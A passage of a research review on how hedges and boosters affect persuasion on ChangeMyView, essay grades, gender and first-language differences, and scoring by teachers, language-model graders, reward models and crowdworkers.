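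This is better evidence than either the count or the rate on its own, and it suggests that hedges and boosters have little effect on who wins a delta, though it doesn't prove that they have none. Replies with more self-references did worse, and since "I think" and "I believe" contain a self-reference, that feature may have absorbed part of a penalty for hedging. Ta and colleagues also found lower odds of a delta for replies that scored high on a group of features that included hedges, pleasant words and forceful words, but this mix makes the result weak evidence about hedges in particular.

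The results for single sentences are harder to interpret. On ChangeMyView, hedges in the first or last sentence made no detectable difference, but the first-sentence estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a gain of 3% per hedge. In the IBM data, a hedge in the first sentence was associated with a larger drop than a hedge elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments by Durik and colleagues, in which hedged evidence did more harm than hedged interpretations. Debaters may usually open with their conclusion, but a sentence's position is only a rough guide to its role in an argument.

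### What else could explain the IBM result

The lower ratings in the IBM data remain after a correction for length, but they don't necessarily show that raters minded expressions of doubt. The organisers told contributors to keep their arguments impersonal, and raters judged them as material for a friend's speech. "I think that" would use up three of the 36 words available, and it would sound odd coming from another speaker. A rater could mark an argument down for either reason.

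Findings on personal stories offer some support for this explanation. Quensel and colleagues found that arguments containing stories also received lower ratings in the IBM data but were more likely to earn a delta on ChangeMyView. Telling a story doesn't express uncertainty, so the raters may have been reacting to personal language in general.

Skill is another possible cause. The contributors ranged from experienced members of debating clubs to people in the audience. If the experienced debaters hedged less and also argued better, hedged arguments would get lower ratings even if raters ignored the hedges. The regression did not include a measure of the contributors' experience.

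The software also counted some phrases as hedges when they expressed little doubt. Besides "should", the word lists that Quensel and colleagues used included "can" and "believe". One IBM argument began by saying that gambling "can be addictive", and the software marked "can" as a hedge, although the sentence states a fact with little doubt. Every rater approved of that argument. On ChangeMyView, the software marked "don't know" in a successful reply that said "I don't know where I'd be without these sports", where the phrase is closer to a booster than a hedge.

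If mistakes like these were random, they would usually hide a real effect. But "should" is common in arguments about policy, and "can" is common in arguments about consequences, so the mistakes may depend on the kind of argument people made. The lists used by Tan and colleagues and Ta and colleagues have a similar weakness, since both drew on a study of uncertain language in medical records, and doctors may express doubt differently from Reddit users.

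### Open-minded posters and changing conversations

Everyone who posts on ChangeMyView has invited strangers to disagree with them, which limits who the results apply to. Tan and colleagues compared replies to the same poster, so differences in posters' openness can't explain why one reply succeeded and another failed. But the comparison needed both successful and unsuccessful replies, so it left out the discussions in which nobody changed the poster's view, about 70% of the busier ones they examined. Ta and colleagues likewise used only posts that had led to at least one delta. A councillor who has publicly promised a bypass may respond to a hedge quite differently from someone who has asked to be proved wrong.

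The course of a conversation can also affect how much people hedge. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that people who were challenged in five Reddit communities had already been hedging more than similar users. Their hedging then rose more steeply, although much of the rise seems to have continued an earlier trend. On ChangeMyView, a challenger who sees the poster starting to agree may become more tentative out of courtesy, in which case persuasion would cause the hedging. This complicates comparisons of whole exchanges, but much less so comparisons of opening replies, which challengers write before the poster has answered them.

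*ARGUS* (2026), which examined whether stories help people win deltas on ChangeMyView, shows how to deal with some of these problems. Its analysis of 963,253 comments controlled for length and allowed for differences in how persuasively people write and how readily they award deltas. Repeating the analysis with hedges in place of stories would clearly improve on the existing results, though it still couldn't rule out differences in the quality of the arguments.

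### Politeness and receptive language

Hedged replies are often also courteous, and the courtesy may be what persuades people. One unsuccessful ChangeMyView reply told the poster "that thinking is very dumb" and contained no hedges, but adding "perhaps" probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Quensel and colleagues found that replies expressing disgust, or using language associated with guilt and shame, were less likely to earn a delta. Their examples suggest that people often aimed such language at the person they were arguing with.

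In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied a broader style that includes hedging. They define receptiveness as using language to show a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. In one experiment, they gave writers a "recipe" for sounding receptive, and readers found the resulting messages more persuasive. Wikipedia editors who wrote receptively also received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

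The later paper *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* gives a clearer idea of how much hedges contribute. It combined 2,860 short messages to people on the other side of an argument about policing or campus sexual assault. Readers who disagreed with the writers rated how receptive they seemed, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from the wording. Some of the model's weights were:

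| Feature | Uses per 100 words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.02 | 0.263 |
| Acknowledgment | 0.47 | 0.255 |
| Subjectivity, such as "I think" | 0.76 | 0.047 |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" | 1.97 | 0.037 |
| Limiting adverbs, such as "just" and "only" | 0.39 | −0.053 |
| Negations, such as "never" | 1.80 | −0.071 |

Multiplying a feature's weight by how often people use it gives a rough measure of its importance. The result is 0.39 for agreement and acknowledgment combined and 0.11 for hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think." By this measure, phrases such as "I understand" and "you are right," which a person can use while completely certain of the opposite view, contributed more than three times as much to making a message seem receptive.

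The recipe experiment is better evidence of cause than anything from ChangeMyView, because the researchers changed how people wrote. But the recipe combined several features, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the hedges. Readers also judged how persuasive the messages were, which is different from whether the messages changed their minds.

Courtesy doesn't reliably win deltas either. In *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) found that conceding a point before disagreeing did not seem to make replies more persuasive. They suggest that readers treat concessions as routine because the forum is partly meant to encourage charity towards opponents. A polite "I think" may be just as routine there, and might be more persuasive on a forum where people are usually rude.

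Other debate collections add little evidence about the direction of the effect. Quensel and colleagues cite a study by Luu, Tan and Smith (2019) that linked hedging to debaters' improvement, and work by Habernal and Gurevych (2017) that found more hedges in constructive, less polarised discussions. Neither finding shows that hedging made arguments more persuasive. Debaters may learn to hedge while learning to find better evidence, and people may hedge more when a discussion is already friendly.

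### Testing the same reply with and without hedges

To test whether hedges themselves matter, an experimenter could take real ChangeMyView replies, mark the genuine hedges by hand, and prepare a second version of each reply that omits the hedges but is otherwise identical. People who hold the view under attack would then read one version, chosen at random. Random assignment would remove the influence of the writer's skill, the poster's openness and the quality of the evidence, because these would be the same on average in both groups.

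Deleting hedges also shortens the text, so a third version should replace them with neutral words. Instead of relying on deltas, the experimenter could ask people how strongly they agree with the view before and after reading, which would catch smaller shifts.

A language model could prepare many more versions than a person could. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) includes prompts for paraphrasing an answer with more confidence or more uncertainty, and researchers have used similar rewriting to test language-model judges. But a free paraphrase can change the reasons, length and tone along with the hedges. The uncertainty prompt includes an instruction to imagine a person who "may lack confidence", which could easily produce the hesitant style of the powerless-speech experiments. Someone would need to check that each paraphrase still made the same argument.

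The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose the plain version persuades half its readers and each hedge multiplies the odds of persuasion by 1.03. A version with five added hedges would then persuade about 53.7%. The experimenter would need roughly 2,900 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Most of the laboratory experiments on hedging had far fewer.

A useful experiment would also vary the evidence. Some readers could learn that a bypass worked in seven of ten comparable towns, and others that it worked in all ten. Within each group, the conclusion would say either "will" or "will probably". If "probably" helped only when the bypass had failed in three towns, readers would be rewarding a hedge that fits the evidence. They would be responding to the writer's manner if it helped equally in both cases.

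## Studies of hedges and boosters in graded essays

A teacher grading an essay judges how well the student can argue, which includes whether the student knows how much the evidence supports. People who award deltas on ChangeMyView are instead deciding whether to change their own minds, and the IBM debate raters were choosing lines for a friend's speech. A hedge might therefore raise an essay's mark even if it would make a speech less useful.

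### Why teachers might value hedges

According to Hyland, a hedge in academic writing leaves readers room to disagree. That matters when the readers are experts who will check the claim. Students write for such readers too. Hyland also analysed 240 dissertations by master's and doctoral students in Hong Kong, and the readers of a dissertation decide whether its writer gets a degree.

Uccelli, Dobbs and Scott (2012), in *Mastering Academic Language*, say that academic writing should be assertive but cautious. They cite research in which young people's arguments shifted with age from judgments of right and wrong, such as "people should not lie", towards statements about how certain something is. Teachers may therefore see "might" as a sign of mature thinking, even when it doesn't make the argument more accurate.

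### Hedges in strong and weak essays

Uccelli and colleagues collected essays from 51 final-year students at a city high school in the north-eastern United States. The students had 25 minutes to discuss the assertion that we resent in others the flaws we have ourselves. Experienced teachers gave each essay a score from 2 to 12, and researchers who had not seen the scores counted the hedges, boosters and other markers.

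Length alone accounted for 35% of the variation in grades. A measure of varied vocabulary and longer clauses accounted for another 5%, and the number of hedges for 8% more, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between hedges and grades among essays of similar length and complexity. But with only 51 essays, the true contribution of hedges could plausibly be from under 1% to about 20%. Hedges were also the only one of four kinds of marker linked to grades, and picking out the best of several results tends to exaggerate it.

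Boosters showed no link to grades, but they were the rarest of the four categories, so the study had little chance of detecting one. Phrases such as "I believe" and "people think", which the researchers counted separately from hedges, showed no link either. If that result is reliable, teachers were not rewarding every phrase that softens a claim.

Yoon (2020), in *Interactions in EFL argumentative writing*, summarises two older studies that compared high-rated and low-rated essays by students writing in English as a second language. Intaraprawat and Steffensen (1995) found more hedges and more boosters in the high-rated essays. Lee and Deakin (2016) compared 25 successful and 25 less successful essays by Chinese undergraduates, and added 25 successful essays by native English speakers. Both successful groups hedged more than the less successful one, but the groups did not differ significantly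 in their use of boosters. Yoon suggests that the booster results may differ because the first study covered students with many different first languages.

Larger collections of essays give less support to the simple rule that hedges earn marks. Ho and Li (2018), in *The use of metadiscourse and persuasion*, analysed 181 timed essays by first-year university students for metadiscourse, which means words that organise a text or express the writer's attitude, including hedges and boosters. High-rated and low-rated essays differed significantly in only a few of these markers.

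DaSilva (2025), in *The Role of Organization and Stance Markers in the Persuasive Writing*, studied 346 essays by American middle-school pupils, half of whom were still learning English. The English learners hedged more and got lower marks. This doesn't show that hedging lowered their marks, because they also did worse on writing conventions and on developing the topic. Markers that organise an essay, such as those that introduce a conclusion, were among the strong predictors of quality.

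Some studies compare writers by their level of English instead of by essay marks. Yoon reports that Bax and colleagues (2019) found in 900 essays that more advanced writers used a wider variety of hedges and boosters but fewer of them in total. Uccelli and colleagues, by contrast, found that marks rose with the number of stance markers but not with their variety. The essays in that study averaged fewer than three markers each, however, so there was little variety to measure.

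Yoon's analysis of 1,986 essays by Chinese, Japanese and Korean students found no significant difference in hedges or boosters between levels of English. The topic mattered much more. Group averages ranged from 21 to 29 boosters per 1,000 words in essays on part-time jobs, and from 35 to 45 in essays on a smoking ban. The smoking prompt proposed that smoking be "completely banned", and some students repeated the phrase, so some of their boosters may have come from the prompt. In a study that mixes topics, differences between prompts could therefore look like differences between writers.

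### Hedges that fit the evidence

None of these studies shows whether teachers reward a hedge because it fits the evidence. In the top-scoring essay that Uccelli and colleagues print, the student writes that "you can possibly make them change" and concludes that the assertion "can be presumed true". The researchers say such hedges make the argument stronger. "Presumed" does suit a conclusion based on a few examples, but "possibly" adds little to "can". The essay also gives several reasons and signposts them clearly, while the low-scoring essay printed beside it mostly repeats that bullying is wrong. A teacher who ignored hedges could therefore have given both essays the scores they received.

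Counting hedges can't show whether a writer's confidence fits the evidence, because "probably" counts as one hedge whether the evidence supports 70% confidence or 99%. Ädel and Mauranen, in *Metadiscourse*, call the results of counting from word lists superficial, because researchers who do this usually don't examine how writers use each word.

Uccelli and colleagues also warn that too many hedges could weaken an argument. That did not happen in their sample, where essays averaged less than one hedge each. When hedges are this rare, a teacher may notice only whether the student shows any caution, and a student could learn to add a "perhaps" to each essay without thinking about where it belongs.

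### How automated scorers pick up hedges

Programs that grade essays can acquire a taste for hedges without anyone intending it. The older kind measures features of an essay and combines them in a formula. A very simple one would be

mark = *a* + *b* × words + *c* × hedges

Training chooses *a*, *b* and *c* so that the predicted marks come as close as possible to marks teachers have already given. Yoon's software could supply the hedge count. It searches for 164 hedging and 174 boosting expressions, and distinguishes "arguably" from "inarguably". In a check on 20 texts, its counts correlated with hand counts at 0.92 for hedges and 0.89 for boosters.

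A scoring program trained on teachers' marks can reward hedges even if the teachers ignored them. Suppose teachers give one more mark for every 100 words, and students write about one hedge per 100 words. A formula fitted to those marks that includes hedges but not length will add about one mark per hedge. A student who inserts three hedges will then gain about three marks from the program, though a teacher would give none. Including word count in the formula solves this problem, provided that essays of the same length differ in how many hedges they contain.

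A scoring formula can also favour certain hedges even if it doesn't count hedges. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) lists features that earlier research had found to correlate with essay scores at 0.6 or more, including the number of long words and the number of words used only once. Using "presumably" instead of "may" would raise the count of long words, although both can express the same doubt.

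Fine-tuned language models learn from graded essays without a list of features. Developers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further until its marks resemble the teachers'. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tests one such scorer, based on Google's Gemma 3, on essays from the TOEFL English test. If the better essays in the training set contain more hedges, the model may learn to reward good reasoning, the hedges or both, because the marks alone don't separate the effects of the two.

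Prompted language models don't need to be trained on graded essays. They receive instructions, usually with a marking scheme, so any tendency to reward hedges comes from their earlier training or from sample essays in the prompt. They may not score essays as human graders do. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that human marks rose strongly with length, while ChatGPT's marks at the time correlated with length and similar features at no more than 0.20. Such a model would be less likely than human graders to favour hedges merely because longer essays contain more of them.

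Asking a language model for separate marks for style and reasoning may not make it judge them separately. Huang (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, searched 25 language models for patterns of activity that represent traits such as grammar, then adjusted those patterns to see how the scores changed. When an essay had bad grammar, adjusting the grammar pattern worked only slightly better than adjusting the vocabulary pattern, and the difference was about 2% of the effect. A student's wording could likewise affect a model's mark for reasoning.

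### Rewriting a text and scoring it again

Researchers can test what a scorer responds to by changing the wording of a text and scoring it again. The results depend on which wording they change. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that adding certain formulaic phrases raised one language-model scorer's marks by only 0.16 standard deviations.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects. They wrote 20 short argumentative essays and made three further versions of each, one with grammatical errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Two models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not the style. Informal language still lowered scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native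 phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. Telling a model to disregard hedges might therefore fail too, although the study did not test hedging.

The closest test of hedging itself used research papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. A language model rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged version, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. Six other models then reviewed the versions separately and rated them from 1 to 10:

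| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Average ratings (confident, hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 |

The two versions tied in the remaining cases. All six preferences for confidence were statistically significant, and some would have changed whether a paper was accepted. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%.

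Hedges accounted for most of the drop in ratings. In a follow-up with three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three, while removing boosters significantly affected the ratings from only one. Adding boosters to the hedged versions did not reliably raise their ratings. By the researchers' count, the original papers contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of giving a paper nine times as many hedges as it originally had.

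Some of those hedges also changed the claims. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate the method with a passage from their own paper, which proposes to alter a text's style "while preserving" its content. The hedged version changes this to "while seeking to preserve," which no longer claims that the content is preserved. That gives a reviewer good reason to think less of the proposed method.

Five of the six models significantly favored the confident versions among both rejected and accepted papers. A reviewer who judged hedges by how well they fit the evidence should have penalized them less in weaker papers. The comparison is only a rough test, because a conference can reject a modest paper for being dull and accept an ambitious one that overclaims. Still, it gives no sign that the models' judgments reflect the respect for caution that Uccelli and colleagues attribute to teachers.

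### A test for student essays

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the hedges or boosters in student essays and then had a model score them again. Such a test could borrow the design suggested for ChangeMyView replies, which varies both the evidence (seven of ten towns or all ten) and the conclusion ("will" or "will probably"). The grader's response to fit would then be:

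(hedged − plain, with seven of ten) − (hedged − plain, with ten of ten)

A grader who adds half a mark for "probably" in both cases is rewarding the hedge simply for being there, and scores 0. A grader who adds half a mark for it when three towns failed and deducts half a mark when none did scores 1.

Here too, someone should edit the conclusions by hand. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, and that software for measuring certainty can miss the change. One program scored a finding's certainty at 0.997 when the evidence "suggested" it, and at 0.999 after an edit changed the wording to "strongly support".

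The test would need many scores, because models don't always give the same text the same mark. For four of the six paper reviewers, repeated ratings of one paper had a standard deviation of about half a point. With that much noise, an experimenter would need about 800 sets of four versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point response to fit. Scoring every version ten times would reduce that to about 80 sets, if the response were the same for every essay.

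Teachers should grade the same versions as the model. If a fine-tuned model rewards "probably" more than the teachers whose marks it was trained on, it has probably learned to treat hedges as a sign of something else, such as length or skill. If the teachers also reward "probably" when all ten bypasses worked, the model may have learned to do so from their marks.

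## Differences in hedging by gender, culture and first language

A scorer who deducts marks for hedges treats two groups alike only if both groups hedge equally often and mean the same thing by it. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly by comparing women with men and first-language writers with second-language writers.

### Women, men and tentative speech

*Language and Woman's Place* (Lakoff, 1975) argued that women speak more tentatively than men because they hold a subordinate position in society. The argument rested largely on speculation, and Lakoff asked other researchers to test it. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies of face-to-face conversation, with 3,502 participants in total. Women used slightly more tentative language than men, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference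 fell to 0.15 without the most extreme 10% of the results.

Like Lakoff, they counted intensifiers such as "very" and "really" as tentative, although these are closer to boosters than to hedges. The gap between women and men was largest for intensifiers, at 0.38 standard deviations, and smallest for hedges, at 0.15. If hedging follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen woman hedges more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time.

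The gap in tentative language as a whole varied with the setting:

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations over 10 minutes, shorter ones | 0.37, 0.19 | Yes |
| Undergraduates, other adults | 0.31, 0.10 | Yes |
| Laboratory, elsewhere | 0.28, 0.09 | Yes |
| Groups, pairs | 0.43, 0.18 | Nearly (p = 0.08) |
| Same-gender, mixed-gender conversations | 0.37, 0.21 | No |

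Every study of undergraduates took place in a laboratory, so it is unclear whether the participants or the setting explains the larger gender gap in those studies. If Lakoff is right that women hedge because men have more power, the gap should be larger in mixed-gender conversations than in same-gender ones. There was no sign of this, but only five samples came from same-gender conversations, so the evidence against her explanation is weak.

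Leaper and Robnett think that women's tentative language reflects sensitivity to other people rather than a lack of assertiveness. If so, many of women's extra hedges are polite, and a scorer who treats them as doubt is misreading them. However, Leaper and Robnett also predicted that this sensitivity would make the gender gap larger in pairs than in groups, and the gap was larger in groups.

Gender differences in hedging may not be the same in written arguments as in conversation. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes a study in which Nicholas Palomares asked people to write emails. Women and men were equally tentative on neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant. Palomares concluded that people become tentative when a topic doesn't fit their gender, so men might hedge more than women on topics associated with women.

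### When listeners react differently to women

Grob and Allen (1996), in *Sex Differences in Powerful/Powerless Language Use*, combined 30 studies and found that men use more powerful language than women. They inferred that people therefore find men more credible, which assumes that a hedge lowers a woman's credibility about as much as a man's.

In *Gender, Language, and Influence* (Carli, 1990), pairs of people discussed a topic on which they disagreed, and women were more tentative than men only when their partner was a man. In another part of the research, students heard a man or a woman argue, assertively or tentatively, that the college should charge students for using its buses. Tentative women had more influence on men than assertive women did, but women reacted less well to the tentative women. Male speakers were equally influential in either style.

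More than two decades later, *If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!* by Bongiorno, Bain and David reported a different result. Its 167 participants read a speech by a fictional senator who wanted deep cuts in carbon emissions. The tentative version added phrases such as "I think that" and "um", while the assertive version italicised some words for emphasis. Participants liked the tentative woman less than the assertive woman or the tentative man, and agreed less with her proposal. Men and women in the audience reacted alike, and the style again made no significant difference for male speakers. A second experiment found the same pattern among 66 students who heard a recorded speech in favour of higher tuition fees.

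Bongiorno and colleagues suggest that attitudes have changed, and that audiences that once disapproved of assertive women leaders now disapprove of tentative ones. That is plausible, but the second experiment had only about 16 people for each combination of style and speaker's gender, and the effect on influence was barely significant (p = 0.048). Samples this small also can't rule out a penalty for men who sound tentative. As in the courtroom studies, the tentative speeches mixed hedges with hesitations.

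### First language and culture

The best-known comparison of first- and second-language writers is Hyland and Milton's 1997 study of exam scripts by school students in Hong Kong and Britain. *Epistemic Markers in NS and NNS Academic Writing* (Vandenhoek, 2018) summarises the results. Both groups used epistemic markers at almost the same rate, 1.83 per 100 words in Hong Kong and 1.82 in Britain. But the Hong Kong students used 60% more markers of certainty, so they must have used fewer hedges, and software that counted all the markers together would have found almost no difference between the groups.

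Later studies disagree about whether second-language writers sound more certain. McEnery and Kifle (2002) found that British 16-year-olds used twice as many certainty markers as Eritrean university students. Hu and Li (2015) found slightly fewer boosters in essays by Chinese learners than in those by native speakers, with all the writers answering one of the same two questions. Vandenhoek compared students on one course in Ireland who did the same assignment. Certainty markers made up 34% of all markers in the second-language papers and 31% in the others, but the study had only nine second-language writers, all proficient.

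Studies more consistently find that second-language writers use a narrower range of markers. A learner who writes "will" may not know a natural way to say "would probably", in which case the word reflects their English more than their confidence. A grader can reasonably mark this down in a language test, but it is weak evidence that the student reasons badly.

Hedging conventions also differ between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, summarise research on texts that include Chinese scientific papers, German popular science and Japanese book reviews. English and French speakers mostly choose moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", Japanese speakers hedge by default, and German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters. Readers may therefore find a claim blunt if it is hedged less than they are used to,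 or evasive if it is hedged more.

Listeners should also take less notice of a hedge that is routine. Rathi and colleagues tested this with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Participants saw a hard geography question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. French and German speakers showed no significant difference.

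Because the same people answered in both languages, differences in how trusting they were can't explain the result. But different annotators had judged how certain the phrases sounded in each language, so some of the Japanese phrases may have been stronger than the English ones.

Hedging can vary even more between academic fields than between languages. Vandenhoek cites a study that found 2.54 hedges per 100 words in marketing articles, compared with 1.09 and 0.70 in two other disciplines. Comparing Chinese engineers with British marketing lecturers would therefore be a poor way to measure how culture or first language affects hedging.

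### From a penalty per hedge to a gap in scores

Suppose a scorer deducts the same amount for every hedge, whoever wrote it. The average difference in scores that results is

gap in scores = penalty per hedge × gap in number of hedges

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta et al., 2025) cites a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. If a scorer marked 1,000-word answers out of 100 and deducted half a point per hedge, women would lose an average of 11.05 points and men 10.16. The difference is only 0.89 points, even with such a severe penalty, because men hedge nearly as much as women.

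With a realistic penalty for hedging, the difference in ratings can be close to zero. In the IBM debate data, hedge counts explained about 0.3% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.055. Leaper and Robnett found a gap of 0.15 standard deviations in the use of hedges. Multiplying that gap by the size of the correlation gives a difference in ratings of about 0.008 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in a single score.

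A small average difference matters more when only the top scorers pass. Return to the job interviews, and assume that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and that equally many women and men apply, with answers that are equally good apart from the hedges. The 0.89-point difference then has these effects:

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Women passing for every 100 men |
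|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 93 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 79 |

The penalty harms individuals far more than these group figures suggest. A man who uses 40 hedges loses 20 points, while a woman who uses five loses 2.5. Most of the unfairness is therefore between people who hedge a lot and people who don't, and would remain even if women and men hedged equally often.

Unequal penalties can create much larger group differences. If the scorer deducted 0.6 points per hedge from women and 0.5 from men, women would lose 13.26 points and men 10.16. That 3.1-point difference would be more than three times as large as before. So if Bongiorno and colleagues are right that people penalise tentative women more than tentative men, the unequal penalty may matter more than the difference in how often women and men hedge.

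The direction of the effect also depends on the scorer. The Hong Kong students in Hyland and Milton's study used fewer hedges than the British students, so they would be at an advantage with a scorer who dislikes hedges and at a disadvantage with one who likes them.

### Stated identity and style in machine scoring

A program can treat groups unequally because of information about who wrote a text or because of how the text is written. A researcher can test for the first by changing only the author's name or description, as the benchmark JudgeBiasBench does with its identity cues, and for the second by changing the style without identifying the author. Hiding names can prevent the first kind of bias but not the second. Changing both in one experiment would show whether "I think" lowers the score more under a woman's name than under a man's.

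Kharchenko and colleagues gave seven language models hedged and confident versions of answers to interview questions, without stating the candidate's gender. On a five-point scale, the hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28. Llama 70B praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of the 11 confident interviews and in none of the 11 hedged ones. The seven models were smaller than the leading ones of the time, but newer models also preferred confident versions of research papers.

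Some of the drop may be reasonable, because the hedges included "sort of" and "kind of", which can change what a candidate claims to have done. The result also doesn't show how many points women would lose. If the hedged answers contained 40 more hedges per 1,000 words than the confident ones, for example, the gap of 1.78 hedges between women and men would correspond to a drop of about 0.03 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.67 for the full change of style.

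Dialect can also affect scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used software to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, into the dialect. After the conversion, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average. All 17 also gave the converted replies lower scores than the originals in mainstream English.

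The conversion software may partly explain this result. In an earlier check of one of the tools, students who spoke the dialect rated its output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated themselves. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. But most of those texts were social media posts, and they came without the prompts that reward models are normally given. The evidence that reward models penalise genuine African American Language is therefore mixed.

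Jadhav and colleagues ran the clearest test of second-language English, in which non-native phrasing lowered the marks of invented essays. Gayed used 12,100 real TOEFL essays, which human raters had already sorted into low, medium and high bands. The scorer saw only the topic and the essay. Within each band, it gave speakers of four European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points more, on a 0-to-5 scale, than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

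That difference affected which band the essays were put in. Of the essays that human raters had put in the low band, the model rated 51% of those by European-language speakers as medium, but only 34% of those by East Asian-language speakers. Gayed's results don't show whether this is bias. The bands are wide, so the European-language speakers' essays may have been slightly better within each band. The study also didn't measure hedging, so the cause could be grammar, organisation or something else.

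A model may also infer an author's identity from the style. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found larger scoring errors for non-native than for native writers when a model had correctly identified the student's language background. This doesn't prove that the inference caused the errors, because essays with the most obvious signs of a second language may also be the hardest to score.

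### The same answer in another language

Translating an answer can change its score even when the content stays the same. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that language-model judges' average ratings of equivalent texts differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges who compared two answers in different languages favoured the one in the more widely used language. The two results may be compatible, because a judge could give high scores to Hindi texts rated alone and still prefer an English answer when comparing it with a Hindi one.

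Both results make it risky to assume that a judge tested in English will behave the same way in other languages, though neither isolates hedging. Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include epistemic markers in its answers to the same questions in five languages. In Japanese, 59% of the markers were hedges, while in Mandarin 80% were boosters. A judge that deducted a fixed amount for each hedge would therefore rank the Mandarin answers above the Japanese ones even if they were equally accurate. GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin, compared with 11% in English.

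## How human raters score confident and hedged machine-written text

Reward models learn from people's ratings of machine-written text, so raters who dislike the word "probably" can affect far more text than they read. Besides rating an answer, people may rely on it, which means acting on it without checking, or change their minds because of it. These responses don't always go together. A councillor might give a low rating to an assistant that answers "I'm not sure, maybe the bypass will work", and then sensibly look up what happened in the ten comparable towns.

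### Factual errors in assertive texts

*Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was the first controlled study of how an assertive tone affects people who evaluate language models. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" for some texts and "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for others. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 texts for errors themselves.

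| Instruction about tone | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in about one in four of the assertive texts, while crowdworkers marked them in only about one in 45. The crowdworkers had no reference answers. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60p for each pair of texts, so they had little reason to spend long checking.

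The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 of 48 cautious texts, 12 of 59 written with no instruction, and 14 of 57 assertive ones. These counts are small, so it is unclear whether the assertive texts really contained more errors. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers was 5 percentage points for cautious texts and 22 for assertive ones, a difference that is probably not due to chance alone. But the gap for texts written with no instruction was 16 points, which is too close to 22 to show that an assertive tone makes errors harder to spot than an ordinary tone does.

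The crowdworkers may also have marked cautious texts as wrong more often because they trusted them less, rather than because they spotted more of the errors. Another part of the study supports this explanation. Hosking and colleagues showed some crowdworkers responses that had been written for a different prompt. They marked these responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression apparently affected their judgment of the facts.

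Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether assertiveness makes a text seem better or good texts simply seem more assertive. The wording of the question makes this harder still, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and calling a text persuasive is already praise.

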